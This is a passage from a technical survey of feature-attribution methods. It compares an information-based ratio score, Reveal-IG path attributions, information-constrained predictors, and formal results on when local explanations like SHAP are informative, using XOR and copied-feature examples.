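This prevents copies from sharing or multiplying credit, but it can leave exact copies with no credit. In the copied-input example, A and C both score 0, although the output depends entirely on A. If the output is A XOR B and C is a copy of A, all three can score 0, because A and C are redundant and B has no dependent neighbours and is uninformative alone.

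The score is also a ratio, so a feature that provides little information can score higher than one that provides more. A feature with 0.01 bits and no informative neighbours scores 1, while one that adds 0.5 bits to its neighbours' 0.5 bits scores 0.67.

Sengupta and colleagues found that the score had its clearest advantage in tests where they added near-copies of features to the data. Comparisons on real data gave mixed results. They describe the score as a measure of association with the model's output, not of cause. The score still assumes a predictor without limits, and conditional mutual information becomes harder to estimate as the group N grows.

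Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, measure changes in the model's output instead of estimating mutual information. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with a broad distribution for each feature and gradually narrows it around the value in the input. At each step, it records how the model's average output changes and credits the features whose distributions caused the change. The credits add up to the total change in average output, so they are in units of that output rather than bits.

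For the XOR of two fair bits, the average output starts at 0.5. If A is 1 and B is 0, the average rises to 1 as the two bits' distributions narrow to those values. Each bit gets a credit of 0.25 if both distributions narrow at the same rate. In the copied-input example, A gets all the credit and C gets none, because narrowing C's distribution never changes the output.

The method treats the features as independent, which avoids giving credit to unused copies but also means testing the model on combinations that may never occur. For images, the path ends with some noise remaining, so the credits explain the average output for slightly noisy versions of the image. In a test on 1,000 photographs with two classifiers, Reveal-IG came first or second on every measure. Its largest advantage was on measures that distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it.

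### Restricting the predictor or the model

An earlier method limits the information that a predictor can use about each feature. Murphy and Bassett (2022), in *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information*, train a network that compresses every feature separately before combining them. The network minimises the log loss plus a penalty on the bits it keeps about each feature. As the penalty increases during training, the network discards the least useful information first. This produces a series of predictors, from one that uses all the information to one that uses none.

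The bits again measure how much information the network takes from each input. Predicting A XOR B takes 1 bit from each input to gain 1 bit about the label. If C is a copy of A, using both takes extra bits without improving the prediction, so the best network drops one of them, but the objective does not determine which. The method shows what information predictors of this kind need to predict the label, but it does not explain an already trained model.

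*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) instead examines restrictions on the model. It considers what a person learns from an explanation of one prediction. The person starts with every model in some class that would make this prediction, then keeps only those that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining models allow fewer combinations of predictions on other cases, at least for some random samples.

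Common explanations fail this test if the class is too broad. Suppose a model gives a positive score to accidents it codes as falls. One report has a score of 0.2, and the explanation is that the score's slope with respect to some measurement is zero. If the model could be any differentiable function, even the smallest change in that measurement could push the score below zero. But if the slope changes by at most 0.1 per unit, the score one unit away is at least 0.2 − 0.1/2 = 0.15, so the model still codes the accident as a fall.

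Günther and colleagues prove similar results for SHAP, which applies the Shapley value to a single prediction. SHAP values are uninformative about the model's output if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but they can be informative if the depth is limited. This restriction plays a role similar to that of the predictive family in usable information, but it applies to the model being explained, not to a predictor of the label. The negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not replace the restriction.
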